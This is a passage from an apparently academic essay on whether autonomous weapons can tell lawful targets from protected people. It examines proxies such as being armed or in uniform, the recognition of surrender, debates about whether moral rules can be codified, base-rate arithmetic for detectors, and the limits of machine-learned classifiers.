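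The three protected people who remain all belong to the enemy's armed forces. Armed herders may be rare at a front line between two armies, where the stricter rule would be most useful, but wounded soldiers are common there. The table therefore doesn't show that cases like these three are unusual. The weapon would also create some of these false positives itself. If its first shot knocks a soldier unconscious without killing him, he is still armed and in uniform, so the weapon would fire again under the rule.

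The table also makes "armed" look simpler than it is, because somebody has to define it physically. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He offers this only to show that the task may be manageable in some settings, and adds that a weapon would need to recognise much more. Used alone, this test would count a soldier as armed after he had dropped his rifle at his feet. It would also count a medic kneeling beside a wounded rifleman, and a child standing next to her father who is carrying a gun.

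Article 36 argues more broadly that detecting a firearm isn't enough to classify the person handling it as a valid target, even when combined with data about clothing, gestures, height or location. The armed medic supports this claim, because his clothing and location match those of the soldiers around him. Even the gesture of firing may not distinguish him from them, since he may lawfully shoot to defend his patients.

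The note compares such tests with "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity but whose identities aren't known. People take part in those decisions before and during every strike, but critics still object that the categories fit the legal definitions badly and erode protection, particularly for civilian men of military age. If they are right, badly fitting signs cause problems even when the weapons aren't autonomous.

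### How far the counterexamples reach

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept every row of the table and still deny that it rules the weapons out. Wood argues that because the legal duty falls on people, a poor sign only limits where a commander may send the weapon. When regular armies fight each other, he says, the main task is matching an article of clothing, and a machine need only do this about as well as a soldier in the same position. He holds that machines already can, and cites Elliot Winter's *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020) in support. This is a good answer to doubts about sensing, but it doesn't protect the unconscious soldier, who may not be attacked even though the uniform matches perfectly.

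For wars in which fighters look like everyone else, Wood proposes a different sign: how a person uses a weapon. He says that when no fighting is going on, soldiers can't tell these fighters from civilians either, and are often legally expected to hold fire until someone acts violently. An autonomous weapon could do the same by checking whether a person is armed and is using their weapon in a way that makes them a target, such as by pointing it at friendly troops or legally protected people. A cautious program would treat everyone else, including lookouts, as civilians.

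This is much better than either rule in the table because it tests what a person is doing, which is also what matters under Article 51. It would spare the herder with a rifle on his shoulder. But it isn't sufficient, because a police officer doing his ordinary job fits the description when he points a pistol at an armed robber, who is a civilian. Under the Red Cross guidance, people who use force to defend themselves against unlawful violence, such as looting by soldiers, also aren't taking a direct part in hostilities. Wood claims only that his test is unlikely to pick out protected people, which may well be right. Designers could try to add an exception for each of these cases, but that raises other problems.

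Wood's answer about wounded soldiers relies on the Rendulic Rule, a legal principle from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. It requires courts to judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before firing, so courts would expect him to notice that the man is helpless, but they wouldn't expect this of a pilot strafing the same trench. He thinks the standard for an autonomous weapon should likewise depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

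The wording of Article 41 supports Wood. It protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, so some of the proxy errors in the table might break no law. But by buying a weapon that cannot detect wounds, an army chooses in advance not to know who is wounded. Wood can reply that armies make the same choice whenever they buy artillery. The comparison is partly fair, but this weapon selects and shoots a particular helpless man, while an artillery crew fires at a position.

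Heller (2023) argues that critics who say machines can't comply with the law because they lack human understanding are comparing them with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers are often frightened and sometimes shoot people who are trying to surrender. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to send soldiers or machines into battle. But it has no bearing on whether a weapon or uniform is enough to show that a person may be attacked, because a soldier's mistakes don't turn an armed medic into a legitimate target.

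### What happens once people know the signs

So far the people in the examples have dressed and armed themselves without thinking about the autonomous weapon. In a real war, fighters would learn how it chooses its targets. If it fires only at people in uniform, they have a strong reason to take their uniforms off.

Fighters already have some reason to stop wearing uniforms, because human soldiers also look for them. But soldiers can change what they look for when they notice that the enemy has changed clothes, whereas an autonomous weapon keeps applying its rule until someone rewrites it. If the army then targets anyone with a gun instead, fighters can hide their guns until they need them. Herders may not know the rule, and would need their guns even if they did. The people who still show the sign will increasingly be those with nothing to hide, so a sign that worked well in the first month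 of a war may pick out mostly civilians by the second year.

Some of these changes would be lawful. John Canning was influential in early American policy discussions of autonomous weapons. Among other limits, he suggested that the weapons attack only forces who are actually firing, since people who are shooting clearly haven't surrendered. Sparrow replies that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon came near, and that holding fire to escape notice isn't a crime. He grants that an army might value a weapon that stopped enemy fire just by loitering overhead, although it couldn't do many of the other jobs armies want done.

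Other changes would count as perfidy. Article 37 of the Protocol defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be disabled by wounds, or to be a civilian. The Article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by such means. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they don't exploit the enemy's respect for the law.

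Perfidy does harm well beyond the ambush in which it happens. Sparrow explains that troops who have lost comrades to a false surrender are unlikely to respect the next one, which may be real. Article 37 may not clearly prohibit a false surrender that leads only to the destruction of an uncrewed weapon, because nobody is killed, injured or captured, but such a deception could damage trust in surrender just as badly.

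### Surrender is a message

Both signs fail for a surrendering soldier, so a usable rule needs a way to recognise surrender. The worked example simply included a condition for surrender. Sparrow argues that this condition is much harder to specify than "armed" or "uniformed" because surrender is an act of communication.

He finds several intentions in it. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so clear that anyone who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. When all goes well, giving the signal changes his status so that the enemy may no longer kill him, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

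The signals differ from one kind of unit to another. Tank crews turn the turret to face backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes up on deck. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn to recognise signals like these. He is more worried about infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle, where it is hardest to see what people are doing and where the two sides may not share the same conventions. (Aircraft are a point of disagreement. Sparrow knows of no widely agreed way for one to surrender in air combat, whereas Wood says that a pilot can do it by waggling the wings.)

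Wood thinks the talk of intentions makes recognising surrender seem harder than it is. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering has to make his intention clear, and nobody else has to guess it. The recognised gestures also tend to disarm whoever makes them, since a man can't easily shoot with his hands in the air. According to Wood, machines can recognise such patterns reliably, and some systems already do.

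He is largely right about sincere surrender. The law makes protection depend on an outward act, so a physical sign matches the legal condition far more closely than carrying a rifle matches being a combatant. Wood notes that a man who keeps shooting while he waves a white flag gets no protection. Feigned surrender is harder to judge when the man stops shooting but means to start again once the weapon has moved on. Sparrow points out that a machine could easily register the betrayal after it happened. But if the same unit then raised its hands again, one would have to be very confident that the first surrender was a trick and that the second had the same motive to justify firing.

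A weapon could accept every surrender, so that it never had to judge whether one was genuine. It would never shoot anyone who had clearly signalled surrender, but the army would sometimes lose a machine to a trick. Human soldiers can't reasonably take that risk every time, because it would get them killed. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, counts the ability to accept greater risk as one of the moral advantages of robots. But enemy troops could then stop the weapon from attacking them whenever they liked by pretending to surrender, and go back to attacking people, so an army would probably not accept this policy for long.

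Surrender involves more than the weapon holding its fire. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides it into an attempt, the processing of the people who surrender, and completion. A flying weapon might recognise the attempt but be unable to take anyone prisoner. If no troops are near enough to do it, Sparrow thinks the men on the ground would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Knowing this, each side might come to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. Some writers hold that nobody can surrender to a unit that cannot accept. On that view there is no surrender for the weapon to recognise, but sending it out looks uncomfortably like giving no quarter, and Article 40 forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors.

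How reliably would a weapon have to recognise surrender? Sparrow describes three possible standards:

- The weapon does as well as soldiers actually do in the field.
- It does as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort to check, which some of them don't.
- It is close to perfect.

Sparrow expects people who judge the rules of war by their consequences to accept machines that only match real soldiers. He expects people who think surrendered troops have a right not to be attacked to insist at least on reasonable effort. The argument for near perfection is that human performance reflects human limits, and machines have no obvious upper limit. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards. If the principle of discrimination is a constraint, the mere fact that soldiers often break it can't make their record good enough.

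Sometimes a person can recognise legitimate targets before launch. Sparrow describes a short-range autonomous weapon used against a few targets already under observation as being on a tight leash, and compares it with a torpedo. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if the enemy ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. A weapon on a long leash might search a wide area for months, and nobody launching it could know who would have surrendered by the time it struck. Sparrow thinks a commander might properly accept responsibility for that risk if it were low enough. But he still feels that launching such a weapon would be wrong, and he leaves the question open.

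### Who has to prove what

Armies could respond to all these failures by changing the conditions in which the weapon is used, instead of the weapon itself. Medics who are hard to identify could carry something that sensors can read. If a weapon can't tell civilians from fighters, the army could order everyone out of the area before switching it on. Armies already mark and fence minefields for similar reasons.

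Article 36 worries that, despite the legal presumption of civilian status, an army that has announced a danger zone may start to expect people found there to show that they aren't targets, when the army should have to show that they are. A farmer who stayed behind to milk his goats would look suspicious just for being at home. A medic without the electronic tag would also look suspicious, although his protection never depended on wearing anything.

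The law of war already depends on people displaying signs. Medics wear emblems, and Article 44 obliges fighters to make themselves recognisable. But civilians don't have to show that they aren't fighting. Whether a proxy respects this arrangement depends partly on how its designers phrase it. If a weapon may fire only at armed people in enemy uniform, civilians have nothing to prove, and the same is true of Wood's cautious program. If it may fire at anyone with a gun, a herder has to leave at home the rifle he uses to protect his sheep from wolves. If it may fire at everyone in a zone who lacks a protective tag, its designers have abandoned the presumption of civilian status altogether.

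Soldiers might also need special equipment to surrender. Sparrow considers giving all military units beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal. This might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but he finds it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents could afford them. The beacons would solve the problem only if they were the only accepted way to surrender to a machine, since otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags. A soldier with a broken beacon could then remain a target even while standing in the open with his hands up. Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether that would be acceptable, because no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

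## Can the proxy be repaired by adding exceptions?

A designer who hears about the armed medic or the herder with a rifle can add an exception for that person, just as software engineers routinely fix bugs. For a weapon, this works only if the list of exceptions eventually ends and a sensor can check whether each one applies.

### A chain of exceptions

The crudest rule is to fire at anyone who is armed. Police officers carry pistols and are mostly civilians, so the designer adds "unless they are police". But officers who ambush an army patrol are taking a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection, so the designer adds "unless the police are fighting". Officers in an occupied town who shoot at enemy soldiers looting a shop are also fighting, but under the Red Cross guidance, resisting looters doesn't count as taking a direct part in hostilities. The designer then adds "unless they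 are defending civilians from a crime".

If *A* stands for "armed", *P* for "police", *F* for "fighting" and *D* for "defending civilians from a crime", the rule is now:

`FIRE = A AND NOT (P AND NOT (F AND NOT D))`

| Latest version of the rule | Effect of the change | Someone it still gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at the armed | | Officer directing traffic (wrongly shot) |
| … unless they are police | Weapon fires less | Officer ambushing a patrol (wrongly spared) |
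| … unless the police are fighting | Weapon fires more | Officer shooting at looters (wrongly shot) |
| … unless they are defending civilians from a crime | Weapon fires less | Shopkeeper shooting at the same looters (wrongly shot) |

Adding "unless they are police" only makes the weapon hold fire more often, so at worst it spares someone the army could lawfully attack. Adding "unless the police are fighting" lets the weapon fire on police again, which puts innocent officers back in danger. The shopkeeper was in danger throughout, because all three repairs applied only to police.

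The rule's wording also becomes less physical as exceptions are added. Radar can reveal a gun and a camera can pick out a police uniform, but no instrument measures whether someone is taking part in a war. Crime is even harder to define by physical signs, since soldiers carrying sacks of grain out of a barn may be stealing it or lawfully requisitioning it.

### Physical words or moral ones

To finish the last repair, the designer has to define "defending civilians from a crime" in terms that sensors can check. The designer could exempt anyone "shooting at someone who is pointing a gun at an unarmed person", but if the looters sling their rifles to free their hands, the weapon shoots the officer trying to stop them. Extending the exception to cover shooting at people carrying goods out of a building still doesn't protect an officer who shoots at soldiers dragging a woman into a truck, so the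 rule needs another repair.

Alternatively, the designer could name what these cases have in common and write "unless they are using reasonable force against unlawful violence". That covers the shop, the truck and probably the next case too. But to apply this exception, the machine would have to recognise reasonable force and unlawful violence, which is the kind of judgment the proxy was meant to replace.

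Critics of proxies argue that exceptions stated in physical terms will keep failing in new cases, and that applying exceptions with words like "reasonable" or "threatening" takes moral judgment. Schieman meets this problem as a parent when he tells his son "Don't hit people", though he probably means something closer to "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you". Even that doesn't cover hitting first to stop an attack, or how hard one may hit back. He considers "don't hit others unless it is strictly necessary", but notices that "strictly necessary" brings back the ambiguity one would hope to avoid with children and robotic weapons.

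Most people accept that a rule against hurting others needs refining to allow for things like self-defence, and Väyrynen observes that they commonly assume a correct principle lies somewhere near the rough one. Parents can still teach the rough rule because children learn to fill in the rest as they grow up, but for a program, someone has to find the correct rule and write it down.

The examples of the police and the looters show only that short lists of physical exceptions fail. The dilemma depends on the much stronger claim that every such list fails, however long.

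### The anti-codifiability argument

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser defend a claim of about that strength. They argue for the first three steps below. The last two are needed to turn their conclusion into an objection to letting machines choose targets.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it out as a complete set of rules that a machine could apply.
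2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgment.
4. Telling legitimate targets from innocent people requires moral judgment.
5. So no machine can tell legitimate targets from innocent people.

They think premise 1 more or less follows from how programming works, and they focus mostly on premise 2. They admit they might be wrong, but say that if they are right, their point holds for every future machine, unlike complaints about the quality of today's sensors.

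Their main source for premise 2 is McDowell (1979), *Virtue and Reason*, which draws on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to behave hold "only for the most part". McDowell argued that however subtle the person who drew up a moral code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong. He thought good people know what to do because they have learned to see situations in a certain way, rather than by working it out from universal principles.

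McDowell also had an argument from hard cases, which the course handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) summarises. In a real moral disagreement, people eventually run out of reasons and can only say "You just don't see it." If morality were a code, the rules would always settle such a dispute, and anyone who couldn't find the answer would just not be clever enough. McDowell thought this misdescribes hard cases. If they really are hard, they may not be about applying a rule correctly. That seems true of at least some of the police cases. Two decent lawyers could agree on every movement the officer and the soldiers made and still disagree about whether the officer had joined the war.

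Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, goes further. Particularism is a family of views that deny moral principles a central role in morality. Dancy argues from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. A rifle's significance as evidence depends on the situation in a similar way. A rifle in a man's hands suggests that he is fighting, but if he is walking forward and holding it out by the barrel, it is part of how he surrenders.

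According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of Dancy's view is that good moral thinking doesn't depend on having true moral principles. Such principles may exist, but on this view they are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead people into error.

For their claim about machines, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence for decades. Dreyfus doubted that a computer following formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour, because so much of that behaviour depends on tacit know-how that people couldn't put into instructions. His doubt was reasonable for programs that people wrote line by line, but engineers can now train a system on examples without writing out the rules, so premise 1 has held up much less well than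 premise 2.

Some philosophers who favor moral rules also hold views that support Premise 2. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser quote two of them. John Stuart Mill thought that hardly any rule of conduct could do without exceptions, and the modern philosopher Brad Hooker says that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. If Hooker is right, a machine might be unable to apply moral principles even if someone wrote down every correct one.

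### Schieman's three difficulties

Coding the law of war, which is already written down, may not avoid these problems. MacIntosh (2016), who considers programming law and morality into robots, says the prospects for doing so depend partly on whether law consists of unambiguous rules whose application is always uncontroversial. Schieman gives three reasons to think that following the law requires much more than applying such rules.

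One problem is that laws differ widely in kind, which he calls the heterogeneity problem. Some are specific and others extremely general, and they may require, permit or forbid an act. He compares two rules of chess: white *must* move first, but a player whose pieces are suitably placed *may* castle. Computer commands are all specific, which is why an operating system can run to 100 million lines. A single moral rule against harming people, by contrast, covers war, sport and quarrels between siblings. Most laws fall between the two. The law of war contains the same mixture. It forbids attacking a pilot who has bailed out, permits medics to carry arms, and requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks from the air.

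The variety matters for proxies because the law permits, but does not require, attacks on enemy combatants. `IF legitimate target THEN fire` turns that permission into an instruction. Good design can address this problem, as the ethical governor did by storing prohibitions and obligations separately. It is harder to see how design could help with a rule so general that people disagree about what it covers.

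Schieman's semantic problem is about what words mean. His legal example is "reasonable" in that same duty of precaution, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, the Article could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. He cites research suggesting that when ordinary people call something reasonable, they are thinking about social norms and the particular context. Norms differ between communities, so two armies could each program the Article in good faith yet produce weapons that take very different precautions. He expects "proportionate", "necessary" and "suffering" to cause similar trouble.

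The last difficulty, global reasoning, arises because people rarely apply a law by itself. Article 23(b) of the 1907 Hague Regulations forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers generally take this to ban assassination in wartime, but a reader who had only that sentence would be unlikely to guess so. In its 1956 field manual, the US Army interprets the Article as banning both assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". Interpretations also change, so a program that was faithful to the Article when someone wrote it might not stay faithful.

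Laws can also conflict with the orders that apply them. Article 38 of the First Geneva Convention makes the red cross and red crescent the signs that mark medical staff and vehicles as off limits. During counter-insurgency campaigns, Schieman writes, rules of engagement often let soldiers attack civilian vehicles without the emblem, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care. Fighters had used similar vehicles to collect weapons and intelligence after a battle. But Article 38 is meant to help the wounded, and some of these drivers were doing that. Any passenger too badly wounded to fight is also protected in his own right. A weapon that looked only for the emblem would apply one of these rules and miss the others.

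These difficulties don't prove that a machine couldn't follow the law. Schieman says whether one could is an empirical question, and he presents the difficulties as a warning about how ambitious the project is. A designer who only needs to know whom the weapon may attack could ignore some of his examples, which concern precautions or treachery. The example of medical vehicles is harder to ignore because it directly concerns whom the weapon may attack.

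### Is there a pattern to write down?

One argument against particularism starts from a point that nearly everyone accepts, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Philosophers call this supervenience. If one armed man is a legitimate target and another isn't, something else about them must be different, such as what they have done or which organisation they belong to.

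In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith build on the idea that moral facts depend on non-moral ones. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. This would be a mystery if right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the non-moral facts, however complicated.

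Their example resembles the chain about the police. Someone hears that a person broke a promise and judges the act wrong. They learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and now judge it right. Then they learn that many more people died because of the broken promise, and return to their first verdict. Each reversal follows from a plain description of what happened. On this view, a sequence of reversals is no evidence that there is no rule, because applying a complicated rule may produce the same sequence.

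Particularists reply that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already has the moral concept. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls this the shapeless thesis, which holds that the actions a moral word correctly applies to have no natural feature in common. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use tin openers as a comparison. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so tin openers don't form a group in physical terms. Anyone who knows what tin openers are for can sort them easily, including designs that nobody has invented yet.

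"Armed" has some of this problem too, although it was supposed to be the physical part of the rule. A rifle, a lorry driven at a crowd and a kitchen knife have little in common except that someone can use them to hurt people. Designers can avoid this by testing only for firearms, but the test would then miss the lorry.

Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't refuted the shapeless thesis and that particularism remains a live option. This leaves open whether the thesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of it. On the weak version, nothing in the *meaning* of a moral word fixes a non-moral pattern, though someone might still find one by studying cases. On the strong version, no such pattern exists. Only the strong version would rule out a complete physical rule, and conceptual analysis alone probably can't settle whether that version is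 true.

Supervenience guarantees something like a rule. In principle, one could list every possible situation in full physical detail, with the right verdict beside each. Both sides of the debate refuse to call such a list a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain why anything was right or wrong. An engineer wouldn't care about the missing explanation, since a weapon that followed the list would never shoot the wrong person. But the list would be too long to be practical. So even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a pattern exists, it doesn't follow that anyone can write it down in time to use it in a war.

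Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge give the programmer more support, arguing that holism doesn't imply particularism because rules may govern when a consideration counts as a reason. "Being funny is a reason to say it, unless it is offensive" is one such rule. They add that people with practical wisdom judge reliably in new situations, which would be hard to explain unless a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. McDowell's comparison between moral judgment and perception doesn't show that morality has no rules, since a fluent speaker can "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even though grammar has rules.

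Dancy answers that, if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Others question the premise about wisdom, arguing that people may gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances. War produces many such circumstances, and if the experts' judgment fails in them, a code extracted from that judgment would presumably fail too.

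Defenders of principles also argue that rules are useful whatever morality is ultimately like. McKeever and Ridge think that adopting a rule in advance protects people from special pleading, the habit of finding that one's own case is different. Dancy recommends looking at the case again, as hard as one can, which his critics find unrealistic given human nature. That is a lot to ask of a frightened soldier, and a rule written in peacetime has an advantage here. Hooker adds that people who follow rules are easier to predict and so easier to cooperate with. Civilians could learn to live near a weapon that shoots only people holding guns, but they would have more difficulty with one that had forty nested exceptions. Each added exception makes the weapon less predictable, and predictability was part of what made a rule attractive.

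Winning this debate would be of limited help to a programmer, because a machine couldn't run many of the principles philosophers defend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, on which every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, from contributory ones, on which breaking a promise only counts against an act. "Being armed counts towards being a target" might be a true contributory principle, but a weapon would still have to weigh everything else that counts for or against firing.

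Richard Holton suggests that sound moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong. A designer could write "if he is armed and in enemy uniform, and that's it, fire", but the computer can check only that none of its listed exceptions applies, not that the list is complete. If nobody thought to list a man's exception, the computer would fire on him even though the clause was meant to protect him.

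### Does a weapon need more than one narrow rule?

The most direct reply to the critics is that a weapon needs only one sufficient condition for judging that a person is a legitimate target, and can hold fire in every other case. It doesn't have to keep promises or judge jokes. Similarly, a saw with a guard that stops the blade when it touches skin doesn't need a theory of harm. *The Robots of Deon* also describes robot ethics as something like a set of safety features.

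Some defenders of autonomous weapons understate the difficulty of programming them. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) suggests that a look-up table could handle much of proportionality: an anti-ship missile for an enemy ship, an anti-tank missile for a tank, and a bullet for an infantryman. It admits that a tank beside a kindergarten is harder, though not impossible. But before the machine could use the table to choose a weapon against an enemy infantryman, something else would have to establish that he is one and that he isn't surrendering.

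Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a better argument, which is that city driving is also full of unwritten rules. A driverless car has to obey a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the law, and perhaps decide whether to exceed the speed limit by 10% when everyone else does. He doubts that identifying uniformed, armed combatants is any harder, and notes that designers can combine transponders, analysis of behaviour, and limits on where and when the weapon operates. He concedes that this is speculation. Driverless taxis have since handled a great deal of ordinary traffic, which supports his point that a machine can do a complicated job without a complete theory of it.

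Dombrovszki's comparison with cars is weaker on identifying people, where he needs it most. A car mainly has to avoid hitting people, and it can do so without knowing who they are. He answers that everyone in war has an interest in a clear difference between combatants and civilians. Armies as a whole may have that interest, but a fighter doesn't when a machine is using his uniform to target him.

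The narrow-rule reply is logically sound, though. Someone who can't write down how to tell every edible mushroom from every poisonous one can still eat safely by picking only one unmistakable kind. In the same way, moral judgment as a whole could be uncodifiable even if, in a particular place, some physical condition was enough to show that a person was a legitimate target. That blocks premise 4 of the anti-codifiability argument, because a weapon using this condition would never have to exercise moral judgment. Holism doesn't rescue the premise, because it implies only that any consideration *could* count differently in some possible case, and a consideration might never do so in the cases that actually arise.

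By the standard of the law, wearing an enemy army uniform while firing a mounted machine gun at the attacker's troops comes very close to being a sufficient sign that a person is a lawful target. Herders and police officers don't match because they don't wear that uniform. Disarmed prisoners, soldiers with their hands up and the unconscious don't match because they aren't firing. A medic firing a machine gun at enemy troops has almost certainly gone beyond defending his patients. The remaining exceptions are unusual cases, such as a captive whom the enemy forces to operate the gun, or a gunner who is badly wounded in the second before the shot arrives.

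A designer who wants to spare innocent police officers can write "never fire at anyone in police uniform" without defining when an officer may be targeted. This exception is too broad, since it also protects officers who have joined the war, but the moral rule allows a weapon to spare too many people. Physical exceptions run into endless new cases mainly when designers try to make them fit exactly. Designers need far fewer exceptions if they deliberately make them too generous.

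The machine-gun rule makes the weapon less useful militarily, because it would leave nearly every enemy soldier alone nearly all the time. As Sparrow predicted of such weapons, the gunners could defeat it by holding their fire whenever it flew over. Fighters would also start to wear police uniforms. The army would then want to add "unless the police are fighting", the same exception that started the trouble with the chain.

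The narrow rule doesn't remove the need for moral judgment either. Somebody has to decide that everyone who shows the sign in this valley this month is a legitimate target, and they can't learn from any list whether they have thought of everything. A commander who knows the valley might judge this well for an afternoon but less well for a whole season. Later changes to the program could also undo that judgment. *The Robots of Deon* points out that a robot's "ethics" is only code, so a commander could switch the limits off selectively, and would most likely want to switch off the ones that keep the weapon from firing.

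## Would better sensors or machine learning close the gap?

The exceptions in the police example failed partly because no sensor could check them and partly because somebody had to think of each one in advance. Technology might help with both problems, since sensors keep improving and engineers can now train a program on thousands of examples instead of writing out a rule. How much this would help depends on the kind of mistake the weapon makes.

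### Sensing errors and proxy errors

A sharper camera would prevent many sensing errors, such as mistaking a farmer's spade for a rifle, but not proxy errors, such as targeting a herder who really is carrying a rifle. It may even put the herder in more danger, because a poor camera might have missed his rifle.

Sensing errors have been common in practice. Maven, the American military's AI targeting software, correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then and may well come to spot rifles better than any soldier can, so we should also consider what would happen if it became perfect.

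### A perfect detector in a town

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 20 are enemy fighters and 980 are civilians. Ninety per cent of the fighters are armed, and so are 10% of the civilians, including herders, police officers and shopkeepers. (All the numbers are invented.) Even a detector that never makes a mistake about weapons would flag 18 fighters and 98 civilians, so only 15.5% of the people it flagged would be fighters.

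A worse detector would miss 5% of armed people and flag 2% of unarmed ones. The table compares it with the previous one and adds a stretch of the front line where the proportions are reversed. The fractions are averages.

| | Town, flawed detector | Town, perfect detector | Front, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 20 | 20 | 980 |
| Civilians present | 980 | 980 | 20 |
| Fighters flagged | 17.1 | 18 | 882 |
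| Civilians flagged | 110.7 | 98 | 2 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 13.4% | 15.5% | 99.8% |

In the town, perfecting the detector raises the share of flagged people who are fighters by about two percentage points. It spares about 18 unarmed civilians whom the flawed detector would have flagged by mistake, but it also flags about five armed civilians whom the flawed one would have missed. Moving the perfect detector from the town to the front raises the share by more than 84 points.

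The difference comes from the base rate, the proportion of fighters among the people present. In the town, the odds that a random adult is a fighter are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Guns are nine times as common among fighters as among civilians (90% against 10%), so seeing a gun multiplies the odds by nine. The odds become 9 to 49, a probability of 15.5%. At the front, the odds start at 49 to 1, and seeing a gun raises them to 441 to 1.

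By the same calculation, a sign would have to be 4,851 times as common among fighters as among civilians for 99% of the people flagged in the town to be fighters. If 90% of the fighters showed it, on average fewer than one of the 980 civilians could. No improvement in the camera can make "is armed" such a sign, because 98 of the civilians really are armed.

An accuracy figure for a weapon therefore means little unless it comes with a place and a time. This partly supports Nathan Wood's view that a poor sign should limit where commanders send the weapon. But the weapon's accuracy looks better at the front only because there are fewer civilians to flag. It still flags one in ten of them, so each civilian is in as much danger there as in the other place, and it flags every armed civilian in both. If discrimination is a constraint, selecting those two people violates it however many fighters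 the weapon also flags. The example also treats every fighter as a legitimate target, which leaves out the wounded and the captured, who are most common at the front.

### Learning a rule from examples

Machine learning could improve the detection of a sign such as a rifle, but it could also replace the sign with patterns learned from examples. To build a learned classifier, engineers collect examples, such as drone images, and people label each one, for instance as "combatant" or "civilian". Nobody programs the classifier to look for rifles. It starts with a huge number of adjustable values, and its first answers are little better than guesses. For each image, the training procedure compares the program's answer with the label and adjusts the values to bring the next answer slightly closer. After many rounds, the program responds to features, which are patterns in the data that tend to go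 with one label or the other. These might include the line of a rifle barrel, the way a group of men spreads out on a road, and patterns that no person has a word for.

The engineers then test the classifier on labelled images kept out of training. In use, it gives each new person a certainty between 0 and 1, which the weapon compares with a threshold, as the ethical governor did.

The legal philosopher John Danaher uses machine learning to answer the anti-codifiability argument, which holds that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write that judgment as rules. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, he points out that a programmer can instead supply only a statistical method, which the machine uses to infer its own principles from many sample cases. Danaher grants that the technique has problems, but he would avoid absolute claims about what it can't do, since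 such claims about artificial intelligence tend to turn out false.

His reply addresses the argument as its defenders stated it. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that moral words follow a pattern in the non-moral facts, a machine might learn that pattern from examples, without anyone having to finish the list of exceptions.

Schieman doubts that a commander could rely on a machine trained on lawful actions in war. He argues that such a machine would not learn that intentionally targeting civilians is always illegal. At best, it would learn "something closely resembling that law". He sees a vast moral difference between a rule that forbids targeting civilians outright and one that forbids it only when other things are equal.

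To show how behaviour can fit a rule without being guided by it, he describes himself typing at his desk. His behaviour fits a rule against unjustified killing, but it also fits a rule that he must wear shoes while using the computer, and infinitely many others. Someone who only watched him couldn't tell which rules, if any, were guiding him. A classifier's training data have the same weakness. If every fighter in the images wears boots and every civilian wears sandals, "spare civilians" and "spare people in sandals" fit the labels equally well. A classifier that learned the sandals rule would score perfectly on those images but fail to spare a civilian in boots. Engineers often can't find the problem by inspecting the trained model, because it consists of millions of values rather than a written rule.

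Schieman also complains that trained systems are brittle. They do well on cases that fall between their training examples but struggle with cases outside that range. This complaint is weaker now than when he made it, because newer models can handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. The worry that we don't know which rule a machine has learned has held up better.

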